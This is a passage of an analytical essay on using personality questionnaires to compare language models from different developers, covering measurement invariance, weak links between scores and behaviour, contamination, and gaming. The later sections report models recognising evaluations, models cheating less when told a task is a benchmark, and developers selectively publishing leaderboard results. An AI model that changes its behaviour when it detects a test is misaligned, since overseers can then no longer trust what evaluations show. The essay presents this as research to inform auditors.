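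Balancing a scale doesn't correct for other response habits. Suppose two models agree with every positive item and disagree with every reverse-keyed one, but the first answers with 5 and 1 while the second uses the milder 4 and 2. On a balanced scale, they score 5.0 and 4.0. The first may be more agreeable, or it may just be less cautious in its choice of words. Meyer and colleagues left such tendencies out of their model to keep it simple.

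### What the invariance tests found

Psychologists have formal tests for whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, by Sühr, Dorner and two colleagues, was the first thorough attempt to apply them to language models. It covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so its results are now out of date.

The team began with reverse-keyed items, using a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, they subtracted each respondent's average on those items from their average on the positively keyed ones. A consistent respondent should get about 0, as people did on average. GPT-4 got 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got 1.5. GPT-4's figure was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

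This gap is twice the bias in the rule above. On the scale with eight positive items and two reverse-keyed ones, GPT-3.5 would therefore have scored 0.27 higher than an equally agreeable GPT-4. Huang and colleagues correctly object that the positive and reverse-keyed items are not strict opposites, so a respondent can reasonably agree with both, but people who answered the same items did not show the gap.

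The researchers next examined the factor structure. In human data, the 60 items of the BFI-2 fall into five groups, one for each trait, and the reverse-keyed items in each group run in the opposite direction to the rest. The researchers gave each model 100 short personas to create some variation, and looked for the same five groups. None of the models produced them, though GPT-4 partly separated the reverse-keyed items from the others.

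They also calculated how well the five-trait model fitted the answers, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable. GPT-4 scored 0.53 to 0.58 depending on the set-up, and the other two language models scored 0.36 or less. Human answers to the 50-item questionnaire reached only 0.71. Human answers to the BFI-2 come close to an acceptable fit when the model for each trait also includes its facets and a factor for acquiescence, but fitting those models to the language models' answers never produced a solution.

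An auditor comparing two developers' models also needs to test whether the questionnaire measures both in the same way, and nobody reached that test. As before, the expected answer to item i is aᵢ + bᵢ × trait level. Psychologists first check that the same groups of items appear in both populations, then that each bᵢ is equal, and then that each aᵢ is equal. Sühr and colleagues mention in their later position paper that weaker forms of invariance, such as equal bᵢ alone, can be useful, but these are not enough for comparing averages, because a difference in aᵢ shifts the average directly. No model passed the first stage in the 2023 study, so it could not go on to the others, and it left comparisons between families of models to future work.

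Contreras comes closest to a current check between developers, using items he wrote for AI systems. He left out each of 17 developers in turn and recalculated the five factors. Between 90 and 100% of the items stayed with their original factor, so the structure did not depend on any one company, except for verbosity, which changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. This is encouraging for questionnaires written for AI systems, but it does not show that equal scores mean equal levels of the trait, and the overall fit of his five factors was poor by the usual standards.

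### What differs between developers under one protocol

Even if every tester used the same balanced questionnaire and the same ten formats, the test would not be quite the same for every model. This is partly because developers train their models to talk about being an AI in different ways, which can affect their answers to many items. For example, "I like to go to parties" has no obvious true answer for a chatbot. One model may answer as a friendly person would, another may choose the midpoint, and a third may disagree because it has no body.

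*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models a clinical questionnaire about eating disorders. When the models played an assigned patient, the scores of five of the six models tested varied by only 2 to 4% on average over 50 runs. When they had no patient to play, different models' scores spanned nearly the whole scale. This spread probably reflects how each model handles questions that don't apply to it, since chatbots don't eat and can hardly differ in disordered eating.

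Rewriting the items may make developers' models more comparable, but this is still an open question. Tosato and colleagues changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects" and made similar changes throughout both of their questionnaires. Answers were no more stable than before, though stability was not the main problem with such items.

Refusals also depend on both the model and the item. Contreras avoided words such as "feel" and asked only about observable tendencies. His refusal rates were below 0.1% for all 25 models, whereas 13% of items in the nine-model study described earlier had no valid answer. Research teams treat missing answers differently. Sühr and colleagues recorded them as a 3, while Tosato and colleagues threw out the entire run if a single answer was invalid. That second rule could discard most of the runs of a model that often declines.

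Testers also cannot make some settings equal across models. Tosato and colleagues normally set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0, but they had to raise it to 0.6 for their experiment on reasoning because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. xAI offers the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4.2 as separate models, OpenAI's open-weight models have three levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, so a tester can't turn reasoning off for every developer's models. Output can vary even at a temperature of 0. Messing cites work in which accuracy on the same benchmark varied at that setting with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points because of differences in computing infrastructure.

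The unequal access to token probabilities mentioned earlier matters less. Seven of Contreras's models gave access to these probabilities, and for those models the probability-weighted score correlated at 0.999 with a simple average over 30 runs. A tester can therefore use generated text for every developer and lose almost no information.

Models also change over time. Huang and colleagues repeated the BFI on GPT-3.5 Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, which included a switch to a new version. They compared the highest and lowest result on each trait with the average, and only one of the ten comparisons was significant, a rise in agreeableness from 4.20 to 4.37. One update to one old model is weak evidence that scores are stable, and a larger update could change them more. Withdrawn versions are a more certain problem. Meyer and colleagues tested a preview of Gemini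 in April 2026 that Google has since retired, so nobody can repeat that part of their study.

Auditors usually test a model through the API, while the public uses a product with its own system prompt, and often with memory of earlier conversations and tools such as web search. Messing counts this surrounding software as another variation of the prompt that affects the score. A school authority choosing between two tutoring products would want the products tested. But each product has a different prompt, which the authority may not be able to see, so the comparison would cover the developers' instructions as well as the models. Testing the models without the surrounding software would make the conditions more equal, but the results would be less relevant to pupils, who would use the full products.

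### What a shared protocol would fix and disclose

A protocol can deal with many of these problems by fixing what testers are able to control and making them report the rest. Based on the studies above, it would need to cover at least the following:

| Detail | Fixed for every model | Disclosed with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Wording, language, and equal numbers of positive and reverse-keyed items for each trait | Raw averages for each kind of item, and the estimated bias |
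| Formats | A set of ten or more combinations of instruction, option label and option order | The score under each format, and a margin of error that includes differences between formats |
| Conversation | One item per fresh conversation | Results of any extra test with the history included |
| System prompt | One short prompt | Whether the public product uses a different one |
| Sampling | Temperature and number of runs | Any developer whose interface does not allow the setting |
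| Reasoning | Off where possible, with a second test with it on | The mode and effort level used |
| Missing answers | Number of retries, and one scoring rule | The share of missing answers for each trait |
| Version | A short period in which all models take the test | Exact model identifier, dates and means of access |

The margin of error would by itself prevent many false rankings. With a margin of ±0.26, as in the example with ten formats, the auditor could report that a model scoring 4.5 was higher than one scoring 3.9, but would have to report 4.5 and 4.3 as a tie.

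None of this would make the models interpret the items in the same way. A developer's training on how to talk about feelings would still shift some answers, a model that always reasons would still answer under different conditions from one that never does, and a preference for mild answers would still look like a milder character. An auditor can check how much the training on feelings matters by scoring the questionnaire twice, once with all the items and once without those that mention feelings, a body or a social life. If the two developers rank in a different order the second time, the results don't support publishing a ranking.

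## Whether differences in scores predict differences in behaviour

A careful protocol can show that one model reliably scores higher on agreeableness than another, but a school authority also needs to know whether the higher-scoring model will treat pupils better. To find out, researchers have to give the same questionnaire to many developers' models, measure how each model behaves in separate tasks, and check whether the two rankings match.

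### Links within one model and links between models

Much of the published evidence comes from a different comparison. Researchers take one model, vary its prompt or settings, and check whether its score and its behaviour change together. They can find a strong link this way even if the questionnaire ranks different developers' models in the wrong order. Here are invented results for two tutoring models under three prompts:

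| Prompt | Tutor A: score | Tutor A: kind replies | Tutor B: score | Tutor B: kind replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 3.0 | 80% | 4.0 | 60% |
| Neutral | 3.5 | 85% | 4.5 | 65% |
| Warm | 4.0 | 90% | 5.0 | 70% |

For each tutor, the score and the share of kind replies always rise together. But B is kind less often than A and still scores a full point higher under every prompt, perhaps because its developer trained it to describe itself generously. The questionnaire would help someone adjust one tutor's prompt, but a school authority that used it to choose between the tutors would buy the less kind one.

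The correlation of 0.67 that Serapio-García and colleagues found between questionnaire scores and social media posts is also a link within single models.

### The Personality Illusion

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of questionnaires against behaviour. They gave the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals) to 12 instruction-trained models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them. They ran each model 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three short system prompts and three temperature settings.

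The same models then did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- **Risk-taking.** The model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card loses points and ends the game.
- **Stereotyping.** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, rates its confidence, and later rates it again. This gives two measures: whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the two ratings agree.
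- **Sycophancy.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees a user argue for the opposite answer. The score is how often it switches.

The expected direction of most links between scores and behaviour came from earlier research on people. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, so more agreeable models were expected to switch their answers more often.

Six traits, five measures and 12 models gave up to 360 possible links between scores and behaviour. About 24% were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance, so scores and behaviour did sometimes move together. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the expected direction, about what chance would give, and an auditor can't use a link without knowing its direction in advance.

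Larger models did somewhat better. Of all links, significant or not, 64% were in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly above 50%.

These percentages describe links within each model across its 27 runs, so they do not directly test comparisons between developers. Han and colleagues also pooled the models, which brings in some of the differences between them, but the results were no more consistent. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the six small models but more among the six large ones, so the pattern in the small models would have predicted the wrong direction for the large ones.

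The researchers also told models to be agreeable or self-regulated, using three styles of prompt, and tested how well each measure revealed that a model had received the instruction. The table gives the factor by which the odds that a model had been assigned a persona changed when the measure rose by one standard deviation. A factor of 1 means that the measure did not help detect the persona.

| Persona | Questionnaire score for that trait | Behaviour |
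|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 37 to 81 | 0.95 to 1.4 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 9 to 18 | 0.9 to 1.2 (risk-taking) |

The questionnaire easily detected the personas, but the personas had no significant effect on risk-taking and only a small effect on sycophancy, which depended on the style of prompt. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots with deliberately designed personalities. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, the chatbots' self-reports differed from the personality that people perceived in conversation.

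Supporters can object to the choice of tasks. None of the tasks measures whether a model is kind to its user, and an agreeable person can still hold to a moral judgement. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* notes that behavioural tests in this field often lack independent evidence that they measure the intended trait, or still resemble questionnaires. The card task, for example, only requires the model to give a number. The social media posts showed that personas do change how models write, so the failure may be limited to the kinds of choices these tasks involve.

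### Questions about a specific behaviour

In 2026 some of the same researchers examined whether the problem lay with the Big Five. Kocielnik and colleagues compared it with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions to do a particular thing are a good predictor of whether they will do it. In people, correlations with specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20 for broad traits but reach about 0.47 for intentions. One of the new items read roughly "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

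The team gave 11 models both questionnaires and versions of the same four tasks. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour on these tasks at 0.06 to 0.07.

This is the strongest recent evidence that self-reports can predict what a model does, but much of it depended on the shared conversation. The table shows what happened when the researchers moved the task to a fresh one:

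| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The sycophancy result shows how a questionnaire can influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Models that had just answered a version whose items described independent judgement almost never gave in to the user, while those that had just answered a version about deferring when uncertain gave in 43% of the time. In a fresh conversation the rate was 55%. A model tutoring a pupil will not have just answered a questionnaire, so only the separate conversations resemble real use.

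The link for stereotyping remained, but a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers, not fewer. The link for honesty also remained, but it came mostly from three models, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Seven others had correlations of 0.15 or less. Even if a developer showed that a questionnaire predicts its own model's behaviour, an auditor would therefore have no reason to trust it on a competitor's model.

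Assigning the models 30 different personas made their self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next. But the nine models whose self-reports had shown no positive link to their behaviour across separate conversations still showed no clear one.

### Tests across models

The correlations in the previous table are all within single models. Kocielnik and colleagues also averaged each model's scores and behaviour and compared the 11 models with each other. Models with higher neuroticism took fewer risks, as theory predicts, with a standardized slope of 0.63. Within single models, neuroticism predicted almost nothing. Models with higher openness showed more stereotyping, the opposite of what theory predicts. The other six combinations of trait and task gave no significant result.

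The researchers suggest that self-reports could help people choose between models. The neuroticism result is a reason to investigate this, but one successful prediction and one reversed one across 11 models are a weak basis for deciding which model to buy.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* tested 17 models on tasks closer to everyday use. It compared their scores on a sexism questionnaire with the wording of reference letters they wrote for men and women, their scores on a racism questionnaire with the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users, and their scores on a morality questionnaire with their advice on personal dilemmas. None of the three questionnaires predicted behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative and ranged from weak to strong, so models that gave more prejudiced answers tended to behave in a less prejudiced way.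 An auditor who used those two questionnaires to find the least biased of the 17 models could have done worse than someone choosing at random.

The largest set of developers is in the study by Contreras, whose questionnaire covers behaviour specific to AI systems. The average correlation of 0.09 between self-description and human ratings, mentioned earlier, conceals differences between the five scales:

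| Scale | High scorers describe themselves as | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adaptable and engaged | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | staying in scope, withholding judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | cautious, refusing ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

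The last column shows that observers could see differences between the models. People and AI judges agreed most about guardedness, but the models' self-descriptions did not predict how guarded observers found them. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

Verbosity is the exception, but even the self-reports of verbosity matched people's impressions better than they matched the text. They correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

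How well self-reports predict behaviour also depends on who rates the behaviour. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A developer that validated its questionnaire against AI judges alone could conclude that it worked. Contreras could not explain the difference by the length or formatting of the replies, and with 25 models it may partly be due to chance.

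### What a weak correlation means for a ranking

A correlation is hard to interpret as a guide to a purchase, but it converts easily into the chance of ranking two models correctly. Suppose that scores and behaviour both follow a normal distribution across models, with correlation r. Pick two models at random and subtract one's results from the other's. The difference in scores and the difference in behaviour also have correlation r, and the ranking is right if the two differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

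1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At r = 0 this is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Supporters might reply that nobody should rank two models with nearly equal scores. If the scores are d standard deviations apart, the probability that the higher-scoring model also ranks higher on behaviour is

Φ(r × d ÷ √(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets.

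| Correlation | Two models at random | Scores two standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 97% |

At the average correlation that Contreras found, the questionnaire ranks two models barely more accurately than a coin toss, even when their scores are very different. At a correlation of 0.2, it ranks about six more pairs in every hundred correctly than chance would. An employer who hires thousands of people can benefit from this small advantage because it adds up over many decisions. A school authority choosing a tutoring system makes only one decision, and the questionnaire would rank two candidate systems wrongly 44% of the time.

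### How many models a study needs

The correlations themselves are uncertain, because the studies cover few models. The standard way to calculate a margin of error for a correlation is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3) for n independent models. Suppose a study of 20 models finds a correlation of 0.4. Then z is 0.42 and its standard error is 0.24, so the 95% interval for z is about −0.05 to 0.90. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is −0.05 to 0.72. The questionnaire might rank 76% of pairs correctly, or it might be slightly worse than a coin.

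Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.4. By the same method, confirming a correlation of 0.2 would take about 194 models. A study of 11 or 17 models that finds no link could therefore easily have missed a modest one.

These calculations also assume that the models are independent, but models from one family are not, because a developer usually trains its large and small models on overlapping data, with similar methods and the same idea of how an assistant should talk. Suppose one company happens to train its models both to describe themselves modestly and to answer bluntly. Testing four of its models counts that coincidence four times, which looks like evidence that modest self-descriptions predict blunt answers.

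A rough correction gives the effective number of models as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × s × b),

where m is the number of models in each family, and s and b are the correlations between relatives on the score and on the behaviour. For 20 models in families of four, with both correlations at 0.7, the effective number is 20 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.49), or about 8. The interval around a correlation of 0.4 then widens to between −0.42 and 0.86.

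Real samples include several models from the same developer. In the study of sexism, racism and morality, 16 of the 17 models came from four companies: Google, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. Contreras's sample covered 17 developers but included four models from OpenAI and three each from Anthropic and Google. When he removed one developer at a time, the correlation for verbosity ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. Adding more sizes of the same models would do little to reduce the uncertainty. There are probably too few developers training models from scratch for anyone to confirm a correlation of 0.2.

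### Single acts and averages

Supporters reasonably reply to these low correlations that personality inventories also predict people's single acts poorly, since what someone does on one occasion depends heavily on the situation. Inventories are better at predicting a person's average behaviour over many occasions, because the effects of particular situations tend to cancel out. A school authority cares about a tutor's usual conduct over thousands of lessons, so the average is the right thing to predict.

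If a score correlates at r with a single act, and the acts correlate with each other at c, its correlation with the average of k acts is

r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × c).

When r and c are both 0.2, averaging 20 acts raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.41, and the chance of ranking two models correctly from 56% to 63%. But if r is zero, the correlation stays at zero however many acts the researchers average.

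Contreras partly tested this for models by averaging each model's behaviour over 20 different requests. For verbosity, the correlation between scores and behaviour averaged 0.22 within single requests and rose to 0.40 across all 20, as the supporters' argument predicts. The other four scales showed no reliable correlation with behaviour, either within single requests or after averaging.

The human ratings were noisy, with a median of 37 per model, and noise weakens correlations. Contreras therefore estimated the correlations that perfectly reliable measurements would give. The correlation for verbosity rose to 0.71, but the other four stayed between −0.18 and 0.26.

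His questionnaire was not a human inventory, however, so these results do not settle the question for the Big Five. The model averages from Kocielnik and colleagues do use the Big Five, and each covers many trials, such as the 52 moral dilemmas for sycophancy. But these trials repeat one kind of task, so averaging them shows how a model usually responds to a moral dilemma and gives little evidence of how it treats a frustrated pupil or a rude customer.

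None of these studies compared Big Five scores with behaviour averaged over a wide range of ordinary conversations across enough independent models to detect a modest link. Researchers could do this by giving a balanced inventory to about 50 models from as many developers as possible and having people rate each model over several hundred conversations. Behavioural auditing tools could generate the conversations, but people would have to do at least some of the rating, because AI judges and people differed so much on responsiveness.

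## Whether developers or models would game a published questionnaire

The studies of scores and behaviour tested models whose developers had little reason to care about an agreeableness score. If a regulator published the scores, or school authorities used them to choose tutoring systems, developers would have a reason to raise them.

A model's score can improve in four ways without its conduct improving. The questionnaire may have been in the model's training data, so that the model learned the items and the scoring key (contamination). The developer may train or prompt the model to give answers that score well. The developer may also test many versions and publish only the best result. Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested and describe itself more favourably than it otherwise would. The first and last of these can happen without anyone intending them.

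### Questionnaires in the training data

A model that has seen the answers to a mathematics test can look more able than it is. A personality item has no correct answer, but it has a scoring key, and a model that has seen the key can identify which answer would make it look kind.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured 21 models' familiarity with four questionnaires. (This is a different Han from the one who led *The Personality Illusion*.) The questionnaires were the 44-item BFI, the Short Dark Triad, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks people how much they resemble someone in a short description.

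The team set each model five tasks:

- **Recall.** Given only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, write out the item. Software scored how close the answer was in meaning to the real item, with 1 for an identical meaning.
- **Missing word.** Fill in the most informative word of an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved".
- **Trait.** Name the trait that an item measures.
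- **Scoring.** State how many points each answer earns, allowing for reverse-keyed items.
- **Target.** Choose the answer that produces a requested score.

The table gives averages over the 21 models. The figures in brackets show what a model would get by writing a generic description of the trait (for recall) or by guessing at random (for scoring and target).

| Questionnaire | Recall | Missing word | Trait (1 is perfect) | Scoring error, in points | Target error, in points |
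|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 0.36 (0.32) | 34% | 0.96 | 0.41 (1.60) | 0.37 (1.73) |
| Portrait Values | 0.37 (0.41) | 57% | 0.91 | 0.28 (1.94) | 0.35 (2.17) |
| Moral Foundations | 0.17 (0.30) | 35% | 0.95 | 0.70 (1.94) | 0.68 (2.17) |
| Short Dark Triad | 0.24 (0.19) | 31% | 0.93 | 0.37 (1.60) | 0.41 (1.73) |

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strongest for the BFI and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which are also the most cited of the four questionnaires. There is little evidence that the average model has memorized the wording, since recall was close to or below the generic baseline, but individual models did much better. GPT-5, which was the best of the 21 models but is well behind current ones, scored 0.67 for recall on the BFI and supplied 84% of the missing words. It also made no scoring errors on the BFI and achieved every target score.

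Models could have achieved the high figures for naming the trait without memorizing the items. Anyone who reads "I make time for people who need help" can guess that it measures something like kindness, and a language model can do the same with an item it has never seen. Keeping items secret, one of the defences discussed below, therefore prevents models from memorizing them but not from working out what they measure.

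The study showed that models could hit a target when told to, but it did not test the most important step, which is whether their knowledge of a questionnaire changes their answers when a tester simply asks them to describe themselves. It also did not cover the IPIP-NEO, which is just as easy to find online.

### Training or prompting toward the key

A developer can change a model's scores with prompts, without relying on what the model has memorized. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts that asked models for successive levels of one trait and then gave them the IPIP-NEO. In eleven of the twelve models they tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Only the larger models' scores clearly differed between the lowest and highest levels. Scores on traits the prompt did not mention stayed fairly stable, so a developer could raise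 agreeableness and leave the rest of the profile looking natural.

Prompting can also change scores on situational tests. Lee and colleagues used three simple prompting methods to ask four models for high or low levels of each trait on their test, TRAIT. The models averaged 85 out of 100 in the requested direction, and GPT-4 reached 95.

In *The Personality Illusion*, agreeable personas changed models' questionnaire answers far more than their behaviour. A developer could therefore get most of the gain in score, but very little of the gain in conduct, by adding a sentence to the system prompt. A prompt that made a model kinder as well as raising its score would be a real improvement.

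Training can make the change permanent, and a short public questionnaire is easy to train for. Raising the average of the BFI's nine agreeableness items from 3.9 to 4.5 takes 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points, so changing six answers by one point each is enough. The developer knows the exact wording and the scoring key, and can check the result within minutes for a few dollars. With so few items, training on them need not affect the model's other behavior. A test of several hundred varied conversations is harder to game because a developer would have to change how the model replies in most of them.

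The boundary between gaming and ordinary training is also unclear. A company may legitimately teach its model to say it is patient and warm, hoping the model will be, and this may raise the model's agreeableness score even if the company never looked at the BFI. An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell this company from one that trained its model on the BFI's items.

### Publishing only the best result

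The best-documented case of selective reporting on a shared AI metric comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, and a 100-point lead means users prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish a score only for the one they released. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

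Testing many versions raises the published score even if all of them are equally good, because each measured score contains some luck. Suppose the scores of n versions vary around the same true value following a normal distribution. The probability that all n fall below a value x, measured in standard deviations from the mean, is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one does. The expected value of the highest is therefore

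E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density. For ten versions this comes to 1.54 standard deviations.

The earlier example of a questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.30 points for scores from a single format and about 0.095 for averages over ten formats. With those figures, a developer would expect to gain the following:

| Versions tested | Gain in standard deviations | Gain with one format | Gain with ten formats |
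|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

With one format, a company that tested as many versions as Meta did would gain 0.60 points, which equals the gap between the auditor's 4.5 and 3.9. The real gain would probably be smaller because versions of one model tend to react to a format in the same way. If their errors correlated at 0.5, every gain in the table would shrink by about 30%.

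Singh and colleagues tried the method themselves, entering two identical copies of one model and two different versions of a larger one. The identical copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The two versions of the larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It adds that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, the company that led the study and competes on the leaderboard. It also rejects the claim that private testing could add 100 points, which came from a simulation whose spread the researchers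 had chosen. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect. The identical copies had margins of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so the highest-scoring of ten identical copies would gain roughly 16 points by chance. A gain of 100 would require versions that differ. But overlapping margins don't justify the practice, because a company that picks its highest score is exploiting chance variation. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first public reply didn't address this point, and that letting vendors withhold their other scores encourages them to game the system.

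LMArena also defends private testing on the grounds that it benefits users by helping companies find the version people like best. That is reasonable for a leaderboard that measures users' preferences directly, but not for a personality questionnaire. If self-descriptions barely predict behaviour, a company that picks the version with the highest agreeableness score has picked the one that describes itself most favourably, which does little to help pupils.

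Llama 4 had another problem besides selection. The news site The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged entering a version optimized for the Arena, and that the unoptimized version did much worse. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

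### Recognizing the test

People who fill in a personality questionnaire often make themselves look better than they are, which is called social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) tested for this bias in models that have since been replaced. They used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items the model saw at once. Seeing more items together makes it easier to recognize a personality test. As the number of items rose, the models' answers moved toward the desirable end of each trait, such as more extraversion and less neuroticism.

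GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. People's scores on the BFI have standard deviations of about 0.7 to 0.9 points, so a shift of 1.20 standard deviations would be roughly one point, well above the auditor's gap of 0.6. The bias seemed to be larger in the more recent models.

A careful protocol would send each item in a fresh conversation, which removes the cue that Salecha and colleagues manipulated. A current model may still infer the questionnaire's purpose, because it can usually identify the trait from one item.

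Current models often consider whether they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help overseers detect bad behaviour are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

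Developers' models have differed in how often they notice that they are being tested, which is a problem for comparisons. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Before that change, an auditor comparing the two groups would have tested American models that often noticed the test alongside Chinese models that hardly ever did.

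Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

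A tentative experiment on a single task suggests the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line told the models they were being tested and also hinted at what the test measured, so this result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

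Their finding is a problem for questionnaires. A tester can disguise the purpose of a behavioural test, for instance by hiding a chance to deceive inside a routine coding job, but a questionnaire item such as "I stay polite when someone is rude to me" reveals what the tester wants to know. Nobody has yet repeated Salecha's experiment on current models from many developers, so the size of the shift today is unknown.

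### Goodhart's law and the need for an incentive

Singh and colleagues introduce their study with Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before anyone tries to raise a questionnaire score, it may correlate with good conduct because both have the same cause, such as careful training in how to treat users. Once developers are rewarded for the score itself, they can look for the easiest way to raise it, which may leave conduct unchanged.

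Goodhart's law does the most damage when developers game to different degrees. If every company added 0.5 to its agreeableness score, the ranking would stay the same, at least until the scores reached the top of the scale. Suppose instead that the gains vary between companies and have nothing to do with conduct. A correlation of r between score and behaviour then falls to

r ÷ √(1 + v),

where v is the variance of the gains divided by the variance of the honest scores. If r is 0.4 and v is 1, the correlation falls to 0.28, and the chance of ranking two models correctly falls from 63% to 59%. If the companies whose models behave worst have the most to gain and therefore game the most, the correlation can even turn negative.

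Supporters can reply that nobody games a test without an incentive. A researcher who uses the BFI to study how system prompts affect self-description gives no company a reason to train on it, whereas a regulator who ties approval or purchasing to the score does. This is a sound argument for keeping the scores in research, but it is less reassuring about a public metric, even a voluntary one. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project and had no legal force, yet companies tested dozens of versions on it once the press and the industry paid attention to the ranking. Contamination and recognition can also affect research scores, since they can occur without any incentive.

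### Defences and what they cost

A test owner can keep the items secret, as AILuminate does with half of its prompts. Secrecy is the best protection against memorization, but it does not stop a model from working out what a new item measures, or a developer from training the model to describe itself well in general.

The items are also hard to keep secret, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies that use their own interface to serve models on the Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. A test owner would need a contract that forbids the developer to keep the items, or would have to treat each item as public after one use.

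Keeping the items secret would remove most of what made the questionnaire attractive, because outsiders could no longer repeat the test or examine its faults. Publishing the items after each round would restore some of this, but the questionnaire's owner would have to keep writing and validating new ones.

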